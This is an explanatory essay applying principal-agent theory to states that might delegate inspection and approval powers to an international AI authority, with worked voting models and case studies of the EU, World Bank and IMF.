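# Principal-agent theory and the delegation of power to an international AI authority

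## What it means for states to delegate power

Principal-agent theory is about what happens when one party, the principal, gives another party, the agent, authority to act for it. Economists developed it to explain firms, where owners rely on managers whose work they cannot fully monitor. Political scientists applied it to legislatures and the agencies that carry out their laws. Scholars of international relations now use it to explain how governments deal with bodies such as the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Health Organization (WHO).

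Governments often want a task done that none of them can do credibly alone. Suppose several states agree to stop some dangerous activity. No state will take a rival's word that it has stopped, and none will accept a rival's officials as neutral inspectors, so they set up an organization and hire inspectors. But the inspectors have their own views, careers and information, and may not do what the states intended. Governments would face the same problem if they created an AI authority, meaning an intergovernmental body with power to inspect, approve or forbid advanced AI work.

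### The basic terms

Much of the vocabulary comes from the 2006 volume *Delegation and Agency in International Organizations*. Its opening chapter, *Delegation under anarchy*, by Hawkins, Lake and colleagues, defines delegation as a conditional grant of authority. The agent may act for the principal within limits of time or scope, and the principal can take the authority back.

A principal must be able both to grant authority and to revoke it. If the US Congress authorizes the president to write environmental rules and can later withdraw that authorization, Congress is the president's principal for environmental rules. Its power to remove a president by impeachment does not by itself make it a principal under this definition. Lobbyists, campaign donors and the press may put strong pressure on an official, but they did not hire the official and cannot dismiss them. Hawkins and colleagues call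 them third parties. Some economists define a principal more broadly, as anyone who can change an agent's incentives. Hawkins and colleagues reject this definition because almost any strategic relationship would then qualify.

A homeowner who asks a roofer for a roof that keeps out the rain, and leaves the materials and method open, gives the roofer wide discretion, while a contract that lists the tiles, nails and working hours leaves little. A roofer who goes home at noon every day is shirking. Fitting an expensive system because the supplier pays a commission is slippage, which means shifting the result toward the agent's own preferences. Both are forms of agency slack, independent action that the principal does not want. Agency losses include this slack and the time and money the homeowner spends on drawing up the contract and checking the work, so there are always some losses, even with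 an honest roofer.

Autonomy differs from discretion, which is the freedom that the principal writes into the job. Autonomy is the room the agent has to act independently once all the controls are in place, and every agent has some because no control is perfect. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, UN weapons inspectors in Iraq had a lot of discretion because they could choose which sites to visit and how to gather evidence. But they had little autonomy, because the United States and other members of the Security Council constantly pressed them for specific results. Conversely, an agent with a detailed rulebook and nobody checking its work may be freer in practice than one with broad instructions and a watchful board. An organization's founding treaty alone therefore doesn't show how free its staff are.

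Some scholars use these terms differently. Büthe's review of the 2006 volume, *Delegation and Agency in International Organizations*, describes autonomy as room to act against the principal's interests, whereas Hawkins and colleagues allow that an agent may use its autonomy to benefit the principal. *Modeling Domestic Politics in International Law Scholarship* (Linos and Hsiang, 2014) uses "agency slack" for the room to act independently, which Hawkins and colleagues would call autonomy.

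### Why states delegate anyway

Instead of delegating, a state can act alone, as the United States did with the Smoot-Hawley Tariff of 1930. Several states can also agree on a policy and each carry it out through its own laws, as they did with the nuclear arms cuts under the START treaties. Delegating the work to an organization costs money and means giving up some control, so states need a reason to do it.

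States delegate power partly to gain expertise. *The Concept of International Delegation* (Bradley and Kelley, 2008) gives the example of the WHO, which gathers knowledge from many countries and can plan for an outbreak better than any one of them. States also delegate because national policies can harm other countries, as with pollution and disease. Negotiating every detail of a joint response takes a lot of time and effort, whereas a standing body can make decisions as they arise. A third reason is to settle disputes, so that a disagreement over one case does not end their cooperation.

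Credible commitment is the most important reason for states to delegate power in arms control. Each party to an agreement may be tempted to cheat and knows that the others may be too. If an outside body monitors everyone, the parties have less to gain from cheating and their promises are easier to believe.

A government may also want to protect a policy from its successors by giving it to a body they cannot easily redirect. How well this works depends on how hard it is to leave or renegotiate the agreement, and on who controls the body's funding. Bradley and Kelley mention the tribunal that Iran and the United States created for claims between them. The two states set aside its funds in advance, which limited their power to interfere later.

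Delegation of some kind is common. In *When, What, and Why do States Choose to Delegate?*, Koremenos (2008) found that almost half of the agreements in a large data set from the United Nations Treaty Series delegate something, most often the settlement of disputes. Linos and Hsiang cite other scholars who think that substantial delegation is rare. Both could be right, because Koremenos's count does not measure how much power states delegate, and it includes agreements that send disputes to an existing arbitration tribunal.

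Hawkins and colleagues expect states to be less likely to delegate as their preferences diverge, but Koremenos found that delegation to outside bodies rises with the number and variety of the parties to an agreement. Perhaps states that differ more also have more disputes, and so more need of an arbitrator. If so, the finding gives little reason to expect such states to create a body that could forbid things, because that is a much larger grant of power than arbitration.

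How much states give up by delegating also varies a lot. Bradley and Kelley expect them to give up especially much in security matters, and more when a body is independent and its decisions are binding. The same restrictions can also take more from some states than from others. The Dominican Republic and Iran may accept the same restrictions from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), but the Dominican Republic was never going to build a nuclear weapon, so it gives up almost nothing. Under a cap on the largest AI training runs, most countries would likewise give up very little, while the United States and China would give up a great deal.

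### Where the trouble comes from

Delegation usually goes wrong only when the principal and agent want different things and the agent also knows things the principal does not. For example, a homeowner who hires a roofer cannot see the work under the tiles. That would not matter if the roofer wanted exactly what the homeowner wants. The roofer's other interests would also do little harm if the homeowner could see every nail, because the homeowner would spot a bad job and refuse to pay.

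Linos and Hsiang describe two views of why the staff of international organizations drift from member states' wishes. Economists emphasize rational shirking, while sociologists put more weight on inertia and devotion to routine, which can cause drift that no one intends. Member states often lack the resources or political coordination to monitor what happens inside these organizations.

Better design can narrow the information gap but not close it, because states hire experts for knowing more than they do, and that knowledge makes the experts harder to check. Still, international staff are not generally out of control. In *When Do International Organizations Engage in Agency Slack?*, a study of United Nations institutions, Heldt, Mello and colleagues (2022) call slack "occasional".

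### How states keep control

Principals can act before the agent starts work, while it works, or after something has gone wrong. In rough order of time, the main tools are these:

1. A narrow mandate. The more exactly the states describe the task, the less room the agent has. The Security Council's mandate is broad, because it can act once it finds a "threat to the peace". Precision has limits as a guide, though. As Bradley and Kelley note, the International Criminal Court has a fairly precise mandate and still holds a great deal of power, partly because of its subject.
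2. Screening and appointment. States choose the head of the organization, or a court's judges, and try to pick people whose aims resemble their own.
3. Monitoring and reporting. Linos and Hsiang summarize the political scientist Mark Pollack's account of the European Union, which separates "police patrols" from "fire alarms". In a patrol, member states sit on committees that routinely review what the European Commission does. With an alarm, states or individuals complain about particular decisions. Patrols take a lot of staff time. Alarms are cheaper, but they depend on someone noticing the problem.
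4. Budget cuts. In the 1990s the United States refused to pay its UN dues until the organization reformed. A body that lives on voluntary contributions is especially exposed.
5. Dismissal. Member states can replace officials or press them to resign. They can also rewrite the treaty, but in the European Union that takes the consent of every member and referendums in several countries.
6. Withdrawal. A state can leave and take its money with it.

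International delegation differs most clearly from the domestic kind in that a state can leave the organization. As Epstein and O'Halloran (2008) point out in *Sovereignty and Delegation in International Organizations*, a Congress unhappy with an executive agency cannot resign from the country. The United States left UNESCO, the UN's educational, scientific and cultural body, in 1984 after a dispute over press freedom and what it saw as hostility to the West. Britain followed in 1985 and Singapore in 1986. Over the next decade UNESCO toned down its rhetoric and cut senior posts. Britain returned in 1997 and the United States in 2003. So withdrawal can work, but here it took more than a decade, and the states that left had no vote in the meantime.

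The possibility of exit also limits what an organization can do even when nobody leaves. In Epstein and O'Halloran's formal model, each member benefits the others, so the departure of one large member can lead others to leave. The organization can then go only as far as its least cooperative indispensable member will accept. In an AI authority, that member would presumably be either the United States or China, whichever wanted the authority to do less.

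### The ally principle

The standard prediction about discretion, called the ally principle, is that an agent gets more discretion the closer its aims are to the principal's. Scholars usually work this out with a spatial model, in which policies are points on a line or a map and each party has a point it likes best. Epstein and O'Halloran describe discretion as the greatest distance, d, that an organization may move policy from the status quo, so d = 0 means no delegation.

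A small calculation shows where the principle comes from. Suppose the outcome equals the chosen policy plus a shock that only the agent can see, and the shock is equally likely to be anything from −R to R. The principal wants an outcome of 0 and the agent wants an outcome of b. The principal's loss is the square of the distance between the actual outcome and 0. The principal sets a limit d, and the agent may then choose any policy between −d and d. Averaging over all possible shocks, the principal does best with d = R − b as long as b lies between 0 and R, and with no delegation if b is larger. R measures how much the principal needs the agent's knowledge, and b measures how far apart their aims are, so the best amount of discretion grows with R and shrinks with b. With R = 3, the principal's average losses are:

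| Gap in aims (b) | No discretion | Unlimited discretion | Best limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.78 (at d = 2) |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 2.22 (at d = 1) |

If the agent's preferences are close to the principal's, unlimited freedom leaves the principal only slightly worse off than the best limit would. If their preferences are far apart, the principal does better to go without the agent's knowledge than to give it unlimited freedom, and better still to set a tight limit. But the limit that stops the agent from drifting also stops it from responding fully to facts that only it can see. The calculation also assumes that the principal knows b, the gap between their preferences, which is a strong assumption for a new organization with no track record.

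The principle has exceptions. For example, donor governments let six reluctant agencies design the joint UN program on AIDS, which *International Bureaucrats and the Formation of Intergovernmental Organizations* (2012) attributes to the governments' need for expertise.

States do not always welcome more expertise, either. *The Limits of Expertise in International Organizations* (Malis, Rosendorff and Smith, 2026) models a development lender with one dominant state, a group of other members, and staff who only want their projects approved. When the staff are poor judges of projects, they need the dominant state's support and favor the projects it likes. When they are good judges, the other members follow their advice, and the dominant state gains less from its votes. Past a certain level of staff expertise, the dominant state prefers to leave. The paper offers this as one explanation for recent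 withdrawals from international bodies. The model is about aid, and in its main version the dominant state does not care at all whether projects help development. The result may therefore not carry over to safety inspections, where even a dominant state might want accurate findings.

### How far the theory reaches

The 2006 volume set out a vocabulary and a research program on why states delegate and how they keep control afterwards. In its closing chapter, *The logic of delegation to international organizations*, Lake and McCubbins (2006) conclude that delegation to bodies such as the IMF, the WHO, the World Trade Organization, the development banks and the European courts is remarkably like delegation inside a state. This conclusion seems too strong, given how much depends on the right to leave. They also call for more work on third parties, especially nongovernmental organizations, which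 can tell states what their agents are doing.

Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that the approach does not specify what principals or agents want, so each scholar has to make assumptions about their aims. Predictions depend heavily on these assumptions, and someone free to choose the agent's aims after the fact can explain almost any behavior. Obedience is also hard to interpret. In the model of Malis and colleagues, the staff want only approval for their projects, but they act as if they shared the dominant state's goals. If an organization never suffers a budget cut, its staff may be loyal or may just know what would provoke a cut and avoid it.

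### The chain from citizens to companies

A government that delegates to an international body is itself an agent. Bradley and Kelley describe a chain in which citizens delegate to a legislature, the legislature delegates to an executive, and the executive joins other governments in delegating to the international body. The body often has several layers too. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), for example, has a conference of all its members, a smaller executive council, and a secretariat made up of the permanent staff and their head. A secretariat may in turn pass work to field employees, nongovernmental organizations or private contractors. Aims can differ and information can get lost at every link in the chain.

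A state that sits on the governing board can argue and vote there, but it has no seat in the secretariat and has to influence it through the board. Hooghe and Marks (2014), in *Delegation and pooling in international organizations*, use "delegation" only for authority that states give to international agents, and "pooling" for when states decide together in a collective body. They connect delegation with the effort of running large and complex organizations, and pooling with whether states will give up their national vetoes. Bradley and Kelley count both as delegation.

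The chain of delegation would be longer for AI, because companies do much of the most advanced work. An order to stop a training run would normally have to pass through a national regulator. Epstein and O'Halloran note that a domestic agency can usually change policy by itself, while an international organization has to induce each member state to change its own. The regulator would be its own government's agent, and if that government wanted the run to continue, the regulator might not pass the order on. The company would not be an agent in the strict sense, since no government gave it the authority to build models, but it would still know more about those models than the regulator, the secretariat or the board.

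This picture simplifies the board most, because the rival states on it do not act as one principal with one set of wishes. In the formal model in *International Cooperation, Information Transmission, and Delegation*, states delegate only if their aims are close enough and they are fairly sure of one another's preferences.

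## When several rival states share one agent

States can share an agent under one contract or under several. Under one contract they form a collective principal. They must agree by whatever voting rule the treaty sets, and only the result of the vote counts as an instruction. Under several contracts they are multiple principals, and each can instruct the agent, pay it or end its own contract without asking the others. Political scientists use "common agency" for any agent with more than one principal. *Delegation to International Organizations* (Nielson and Tierney 2003) identifies common agency and long chains of delegation as two persistent problems in the field. *Who delegates?* (Lyne, Nielson and Tierney 2006) compares models of the principal in development aid.

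One organization can have both kinds of principal. The member governments of the Inter-American Development Bank oversee it jointly through a board. In 1961 the United States signed a separate agreement for the bank to manage a US fund for housing, water and similar projects. The United States needed votes on the board for the bank's ordinary business, but it had its own contract for the fund.

The difference determines who can give orders. If an AI authority's inspectors answer to a collective principal, an American or Chinese complaint about a report has no formal force until the board votes on it. If the United States and China each pay the inspectors under a separate agreement, either can demand changes and withdraw its funding on its own. The inspectors may then receive contradictory orders and have to choose which to follow.

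### A worked example

Let 0 stand for no limits on AI training and 1 for a complete ban on the largest training runs. Three states sit on the board of an AI authority. The lenient state wants 0.2, the middle state 0.5 and the strict state 0.8. The secretariat, which wants 0.9, sets the policy, and the board can then replace that policy. Each party's loss is the distance between the policy and what it wants.

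If the board can override the secretariat only by unanimous vote, any policy from 0.2 to 0.8 survives. At 0.7, for example, the lenient and middle states would like a lower policy, but the strict state would be worse off and votes no. All three states prefer 0.8 to 0.9, so they would override a policy of 0.9, and the secretariat therefore picks 0.8.

If a simple majority can override the agent, only a decision of 0.5 will stand. The lenient and middle states would vote to lower any higher value, and the middle and strict states would vote to raise any lower one.

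If the lenient state moves to 0 and the strict state to 1, the secretariat gets the 0.9 it wants under unanimity, while majority rule still holds it to 0.5.

| What the states want | Votes needed to override | Policy | Lenient state's loss | Middle state's loss | Strict state's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 | All three | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 | Any two | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
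| 0, 0.5, 1 | All three | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0, 0.5, 1 | Any two | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The secretariat wants 0.9 throughout, so it remains as much an ally of the middle state as before. It gains discretion only because the states move apart and each can veto an override.

The same states would get different results as multiple principals. Suppose each pays part of the secretariat's budget and withholds a fraction of its payment equal to its loss, and the secretariat cares only about money. If the three pay equal shares, the secretariat loses the least money by choosing 0.5. If the lenient state pays more than half, the secretariat does best by choosing 0.2, so that state gets what it wants without a vote.

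The effect of rivalry on an agent's freedom depends on what happens when the board cannot agree. So far we have assumed that the secretariat can act unless the board agrees to stop it. If it needs the board's approval first, rivalry restricts it instead. Epstein and O'Halloran make this point using veto players, actors whose consent any change requires. If the existing policy already lies between the veto players' preferred points, every change makes at least one of them worse off, so none passes. With our three states and an existing policy of 0.3, the lenient state would block anything stricter. The further apart the states are, the more existing policies they will be unable to change, and the less a secretariat that needs their approval can do.

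### What the founders will accept

Governments that can foresee all this will hesitate to create the secretariat. Suppose every state loses 0.5 if there is no AI authority. The lenient state would lose 0.6 under a secretariat that can move the policy to 0.8, so it refuses to join. It would accept a treaty that caps the policy at 0.6, because it would then lose only 0.4. The middle state would lose 0.1 and the strict state 0.2, so they would accept the cap too. The highest cap the lenient state would accept is 0.7.

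The lenient state refuses as much because of the other states as because of the secretariat. If the other two wanted 0.3 and 0.4, all three would overturn any policy above 0.4. The lenient state could then lose at most 0.2, and it would join without any cap. Rivalry among states gives their agent more discretion after delegation, so they are willing to grant it less beforehand. Hawkins and colleagues expect states to delegate less as their preferences diverge, and this is one mechanism that could produce that effect.

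Let k be the loss to each state from having no authority, L the lowest preferred policy and H the highest. The most lenient state accepts nothing above L + k, and the strictest accepts nothing below H − k. A policy can satisfy both only if H − L is no more than 2k. If L is 0, H is 1 and k is 0.5, only a policy of exactly 0.5 satisfies both states, and neither gains anything from it. If k is 0.4, no policy does. A danger that frightened every government would raise k, and so raise the highest policy that the most lenient state would accept.

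Majority override, used instead of a cap, would hold the secretariat to 0.5, where the lenient state loses only 0.3. But if a new government in the middle state wants 0.8, the majority moves to 0.8 as well, and the lenient state loses 0.6. A veto with a cap of 0.6 limits the lenient state's loss to 0.4, whatever the other states come to want. A state that expects to lose votes therefore has good reason to prefer a tight mandate with a veto.

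States give up vetoes in some settings. Hooghe and Marks note that organizations with a specific task tend to have more pooling than general-purpose ones, which tend to have more delegation. An AI authority would have a specific task, but it would also deal with national security, so this tendency may be a poor guide to it.

### Changing the assumptions

Real disputes have more than the one dimension in this example. States may disagree about both how strict the limits should be and how much of a company's code inspectors may see. With two dimensions and a unanimity rule, the policies that the states cannot all agree to replace fill the triangle whose corners are the three states' preferred points. Under majority rule, unless those points lie on one line, some pair of states prefers an alternative to any given policy, so every policy can be overturned. The outcome then depends heavily on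 who chooses which alternatives come to a vote. If the secretariat drafts the proposals, it may recover some of the discretion it lost under majority rule.

The example also assumes that everyone knows what everyone else wants. If the secretariat sets 0.8 and the strict state turns out to want only 0.7, all three states would override the secretariat. A secretariat that dislikes public reversals would therefore stay well inside the range it believes to be safe. Founders may also be unsure what the secretariat wants. If it is equally likely to want 0.5 or 0.9, the lenient state expects to lose 0.45 on average under unanimity, which is less than 0.5. It may therefore join without a cap, with a one-in-two chance of regretting it.

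Side payments can undo the effect of a veto. Moving from 0.8 to 0.5 leaves the lenient and middle states each 0.3 better off and the strict state 0.3 worse off. If the lenient and middle states together pay the strict state 0.4, all three gain, and the unanimous override passes. Such payments seem to be rare. In *Bounded Discretion in International Judicial Lawmaking*, Ginsburg (2005) can imagine members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) uniting to reject a ruling only if the loser pays the winner more than the ruling was worth. Rivals in a security dispute would presumably find such a deal even harder to reach, because giving money to a rival would itself harm the payer.

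A state's ability to leave limits the authority's policy even without a written cap. If the authority would collapse without the lenient state, and collapse would leave that state worse off by 0.5, the state will threaten to leave at any policy above 0.7. The secretariat therefore stops at 0.7, even though the board could never agree to overrule it. Ginsburg points out that leaving hurts some states more than others, and gives the founding of the WTO as an example. Once the European Union and the United States had agreed on the new trade rules, they withdrew from the old agreement and set up a new one. Developing countries had to join or lose their tariff concessions. The two strong members could get around the need for everyone's consent only because they agreed with each other.

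Finally, the example treats votes as binding. Maggi and Morelli (2003), in *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, drop that assumption, because no outside power enforces the decisions of sovereign states. They argue that it is hard to explain why unanimity is so common with models that assume perfect enforcement. If two of our states vote for 0.5, nobody can force the lenient state to apply more than 0.2 at home. A government can also ignore the agent itself, as Iran did in 1980 when the International Court of Justice ordered it to release the American hostages in Tehran. A majority override is therefore less useful than it looks when everyone needs the cooperation of the state that lost the vote.

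### How vetoes come to protect the agent

Unanimity and consensus rules for important decisions (consensus means that no member objects) usually start as protection against other governments, because states founding an organization worry mostly about each other. Bradford, Gadinis and Linos (2018), in *Unintended Agency Problems*, call disputes among member states horizontal conflict, and disputes between the members as a group and their organization vertical conflict. When the secretariat or court later gains power and does something that many members dislike, they need everyone's consent to reverse it, and the states that gain from the decision withhold theirs.

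Bradford and colleagues find the same pattern in other design choices, which are reasonable answers to distrust between states but make the staff harder to control. Governments demand senior posts for their own nationals, which produces a mixed staff whose loyalties shift toward the organization. They put headquarters in small neutral countries, where officials lose touch with national capitals. They also add each member's favorite issue to the mandate, which lets the staff choose among many goals.

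The problem would probably be acute for an AI authority. Bradford and colleagues expect horizontal conflict to be worst when an organization is young, when it deals with national security, when many states take part, and when each state is tempted to free-ride on the others. The founders of an AI authority would think hard about their rivals and perhaps too little about its future employees. A smaller executive board can ease the conflict. The International Civil Aviation Organization, for example, reserves some seats on its council for states of "chief importance in air transport". But Bradford and colleagues doubt that states can often undo the original rules once an organization is running.

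Ginsburg gives another reason formal overrides are rare. A ruling that hurts one party usually helps another, so two states in a dispute will seldom both want to overturn it. Treaties with many members are deliberately made even harder to change, because a promise that members could easily rewrite would be worth little. The WTO's members amend its rules only in large packages, after years of negotiation.

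Unanimous override can work when the agent has displeased every state. Under the North American Free Trade Agreement, companies could bring claims against governments before tribunals. Canada, Mexico and the United States had a joint commission of cabinet-level officials, whose interpretations of the treaty bound those tribunals. In 2001 the commission interpreted the treaty's promise of fair and equitable treatment for foreign investors more narrowly, which Ginsburg counts as a success. The three governments could agree because any of them might be the next defendant, while the companies that gained from a broad reading had no vote. In the worked example, the equivalent is a secretariat that sets 0.9 when no state wants more than 0.8.

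The European Union comes closer to a test of the theory, because it changed its voting rules while keeping the same court and executive. *The Institutional Foundations of Intergovernmentalism and Supranationalism in the European Union* (Tsebelis and Garrett, 2001) argues that courts and bureaucracies gain discretion as it becomes harder to pass new laws. Until 1987 each national government could in effect veto legislation in the Council of Ministers. Only a treaty change could restrain the European Court of Justice, which interpreted the founding treaty boldly. The European Commission, the EU's executive, had wide freedom in principle but few chances to use it, because the deadlocked Council passed few laws for it to carry out.

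The Single European Act of 1987 let the Council pass many laws by qualified majority, which by the late 1990s meant 62 of 87 weighted votes. A threshold like this leaves an agent less room than unanimity but more than a simple majority. If five states want policies of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and an override takes four votes, the agent can choose any policy from 0.3 to 0.7 without being overridden. On Tsebelis and Garrett's account, governments could now correct the Court's reading of ordinary laws, so the Court had less freedom in interpreting them, but it kept its freedom to interpret the treaties because treaty changes still needed unanimity. The Commission gained because it drafted the proposals and had many more laws to implement. When the Amsterdam Treaty of 1999 made the European Parliament an equal partner in most legislation, deadlock became more likely again, and Tsebelis and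 Garrett expected both the Court and the Commission to gain discretion.

Stone Sweet and Sandholtz, in *A Comment on Tsebelis and Garrett*, reply that the article's model is much more limited than the unified one it promises, and that the article misrepresents earlier work, including their own. Their earlier work attributes the growth of EU power to increasing cross-border business, which creates demand for common rules, and to the way each new rule shapes later ones. That process should strengthen EU institutions fairly steadily. Tsebelis and Garrett instead predict that the Court's influence will rise and fall with the voting rules. Other scholars had already noticed that this influence seemed to wane after 1987, which favors the voting explanation, though it is only one case and much else changed in Europe in those years.

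Scholars also disagree about whether governments foresee any of this. Bradford and colleagues describe founders as short-sighted, while Tsebelis and Garrett think that governments mostly understand the treaties they sign and later correct many of their mistakes. Governments that foresee the problem will write tight caps at the start, as in the worked example, while those that don't will grant too much power and later cut budgets or withdraw. Pollack (1999), in *Delegation, Agency and Agenda Setting in the Treaty of Amsterdam*, found that governments gave EU institutions new powers at Amsterdam but hedged them with elaborate controls. That looks like foresight, but it came after four decades of working with the same institutions. The founders of an AI authority would have no such experience with their own agent, although they could study other organizations.

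### The World Bank's environmental reforms

Principals who share an agent can sometimes change what it does, and Nielson and Tierney tested this on the World Bank in a 2003 article. In the 1980s the Bank drew heavy criticism for projects such as a road and settlement program that sped up the clearing of the Brazilian Amazon. The US Congress took up the complaints but could not give orders to the Bank's staff, so it had to work through the executive branch and the American representative, who was one of many voters on the Bank's board.

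The Bank's reforms combined several of the tools described earlier with what Nielson and Tierney call procedural checks. The Bank set up an environment department in 1987 and began to require environmental assessments for risky projects. In 1993 its board created an Inspection Panel to hear complaints from people a project had harmed. The panel is a fire alarm, as the previous section uses the term.

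Nielson and Tierney compared the timing of such reforms with the Bank's lending from 1980 to 2000. They found that the mix of loans shifted toward environmental projects after member states had changed the institution. The result supports the view that staff can drift from what members want until members agree on new controls. If the staff did as they liked, the new rules should have made little difference to the loans, and if members could control the Bank at all times, lending should have followed their wishes even before the reforms.

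The Bank is fairly easy for its member governments to control. Its board can decide by a majority of weighted votes, so the governments that wanted reform did not need everyone's consent. Rich members also regularly renew the funding for the Bank's loans to the poorest countries, and can attach demands to it. A board whose rival members each held a veto would have neither advantage.

Gutner (2005), in *World Bank Environmental Reform*, objected that adopting a policy is different from performing well. A loan counts as environmental from the day the Bank approves it, before anyone knows whether it has protected a forest. In a companion article, *Explaining the Gaps between Mandate and Performance* (2005), Gutner described the Bank's environmental performance as uneven despite many reforms, and attributed this to "antinomic delegation", in which states give an organization complex tasks that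 conflict with one another. Staff who must both lend for economic growth and protect the environment will fall short on one goal or the other, even if they never disobey. The Bank is also a principal itself, because it relies on borrowing governments to carry out the projects.

Rival states seem especially likely to give an agent conflicting goals, since a mandate that includes them all is an easy compromise to sign. The worked example leaves this out. Its secretariat picks a single policy that the board can see, but a real secretariat can adopt the policy the board wants and then carry it out badly.

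Nielson and Tierney (2005) reply in *Theory, Data, and Hypothesis Testing* that Gutner also regards principal-agent theory as the most promising approach to international organizations. The dispute is over how new their model is and whether their methods and data support it. They defend their contribution and suggest ways to study the questions Gutner raises. Gutner's objection limits their finding but doesn't overturn it. Lending records are good evidence that member states changed the decisions made in Washington, but not of what happened to the forests.

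## The IMF: weighted votes and staff who draft the loan terms

The IMF lends to governments that are short of foreign currency, and the borrowers promise to change their economic policies in return. It began in 1945 with 30 member countries and now has 191. It is a good test of principal-agent theory because its staff negotiate the loans and a board of member states approves them. Scholars can add up the money lent, count the conditions, and compare what the large members wanted with what the borrower got.

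### Who decides what

All the IMF's powers formally belong to its Board of Governors. Each member country has one governor, usually its finance minister or the head of its central bank. According to the IMF, the governors normally meet once a year and may delegate all but certain reserved powers to the Executive Board. That board has 25 directors, meets several times a week and works mostly from papers that the staff write. It also selects the managing director, who chairs its meetings and heads a staff of about 3,100.

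The largest members each have their own director, while the others share directors. The Bretton Woods Project (2020) reported that two directors represented 46 countries in sub-Saharan Africa.

A member's votes at the IMF depend mainly on its quota, the money it pays in, which roughly reflects the size of its economy. Each member gets one vote for every 100,000 SDRs of quota (the SDR is the IMF's unit of account), plus some basic votes (Merling 2023). The United States has 16.49 percent of the votes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The International Monetary Fund* (2025), and Japan and China have about 6 percent each.

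Major decisions need 85 percent of the votes. The United States can block these decisions alone because the other members together have only 83.51 percent. But approving a loan takes only half the votes, so it has no formal veto over loans.

The veto matters most when members want to change the rules. Amending the charter requires approval from three-fifths of the members, with 85 percent of the votes. In 2010 the members agreed on a reform that gave China and some other countries more votes, but the United States did not ratify it for five years. The Express Tribune reported in late 2015 that the Group of 20 large economies was "deeply disappointed" by the delay. By January 2016, when the reform took effect, members with 94.04 percent of the votes had accepted it (IMF, *Acceptances of the Proposed Amendment of the Articles of Agreement*, 2017).

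In 2023 the IMF's governors approved a quota increase that would leave every country's share of the votes unchanged. Even so, the increase needs the consent of the US Congress, which had not given it by December 2025. Congress therefore holds part of the American veto, although it has no seat at the IMF.

### One loan, from request to approval

In 1997 the IMF lent Thailand 2.9 billion SDRs, about five times the country's quota. Japanese banks had lent heavily to Thailand, so Japan's government wanted generous terms. The other large shareholders were less keen.

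An IMF loan starts with a request from the government. IMF staff write a brief that sets out how far their negotiators may go, then visit the country to agree on the amount and the policy changes. The staff can choose among several kinds of condition. The government must carry out a "prior action" before it gets any money. It must meet a "performance criterion" to receive later installments, unless the Executive Board waives it. Missing a softer benchmark or target does not automatically stop the payments. The staff therefore have discretion over both what to ask for and how binding to make it.

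The government then sends a letter of intent with a memorandum of its planned policies, and the staff write a report for the Board. The Board cannot approve a loan until it receives this proposal, so staff can hold it back if they expect an outcome they dislike. Directors may formally amend the proposal but almost never do, because the borrower has already agreed to the text. They also rarely vote. Instead, the chair looks for a consensus that reflects the voting weights, and in practice no loan goes through against the wishes of the largest shareholders.

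Apart from the borrower's own representative, directors take no part in the negotiations. *The Scope of IMF Conditionality* (Stone 2008) reports that they do not see the negotiating brief or the staff's confidential reports on the talks. IMF officials all confirmed this in interviews, and directors said they had never asked for the documents. Directors are not shown them because a director who knew the staff's bottom line might tell the borrower.

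The Board has turned down or changed very few loans in the IMF's history. This may mean that directors defer to the staff, or that the staff propose only what they expect directors to accept. In Thailand's case, the staff presumably had to find a package large enough for Japan but not too generous for the others.

### When the large shareholders disagree

Disagreement among shareholders could affect a loan in several ways. Governments with little at stake might accept a bailout only if it is smaller or comes with more conditions. Shareholders might trade favors, each supporting generous loans to the others' preferred borrowers. Or the staff might take advantage of the split to do what they think best.

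*Master or Servant?* (Copelovitch, 2008) looked for these effects in 197 short-term loans to 47 middle-income countries between 1984 and 2003. The five largest shareholders at the time were the United States, Japan, Germany, Britain and France. Copelovitch measured their interest in a borrower by how much their banks had lent it and how closely its votes in the UN General Assembly matched theirs. He measured their disagreement by how unevenly these ties were spread over the five countries (the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean). For bank lending, this measure runs from 0, when each country's banks have lent the same amount, to about 224, when one country's banks have done all the lending.

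IMF loans tended to be smaller when the five countries' banks had lent a borrower unequal amounts, but only if those banks had lent a lot in total. Loans tended to be larger when the borrower had closer UN ties to some of the five than to others, but only if it was fairly close to the five on average. Copelovitch interprets the smaller loans as compromises and the larger ones as traded favors. Disagreement among the five had almost no effect on the number of conditions, though in countries that mattered less to them, it was associated with slightly fewer conditions of some kinds.

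These results differ from those in the previous section's worked example, where a secretariat gained freedom as its principals disagreed more. At the IMF, when the large shareholders cared about a borrower, they seem to have settled their disagreements among themselves. One likely reason the results differ is that IMF staff need approval before they act, while the staff in the example could act until the board stopped them.

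Copelovitch concludes that the staff have more freedom when the large shareholders care less about the borrower. The evidence is indirect. In those cases disagreement had no measurable effect on loan size, while economic facts such as debt and growth helped predict loan size across the whole sample. We would expect these results if the staff were in charge, but also if the study had measured the governments' wishes badly.

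The study is stronger evidence against the idea that staff simply try to lend as much as they can. Loans were smaller while members were reviewing quotas, when staff with that aim should have made larger ones to show that the IMF needed more money.

### Outside money

Staff also have to consider outside financiers, who are not their principals. The political scientist Erica Gould argues in *Money Talks* (2006) that these financiers shape loan conditions. An IMF loan often covers only part of what a country needs, and the program may fail unless private banks or other governments provide the rest. The financiers can therefore press for conditions that protect their own interests, such as a promise to repay them. Hawkins and colleagues would call them third parties.

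Some of Copelovitch's results may fit this argument. Loans had more performance criteria when German banks held a larger share of the lending, and more prior actions when French banks did. Copelovitch infers that Germany and France were worse at getting lenient terms for countries they cared about. But the banks may have wanted strict terms, because a borrower that cuts its spending is more likely to repay. Counting the conditions cannot settle this, because it does not show whom each one helps.

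An AI authority could have the same problem if it relied on AI companies for computing power, technical staff or access to models. The companies could then influence its rules without a vote on its board.

### Three explanations of the same record

Some scholars, including Lisa Martin, think the staff have freedom because the large shareholders disagree with one another. Stone thinks they have it because the large shareholders mostly want the same things from borrowers, such as careful budgets and open markets, and the IMF hires economists who want them too. Governments therefore have little reason to watch ordinary loans closely. But when an important ally is in trouble, the United States temporarily takes control. The other large members tolerate this as long as it is infrequent, because it gives the United States a reason to stay in the IMF.

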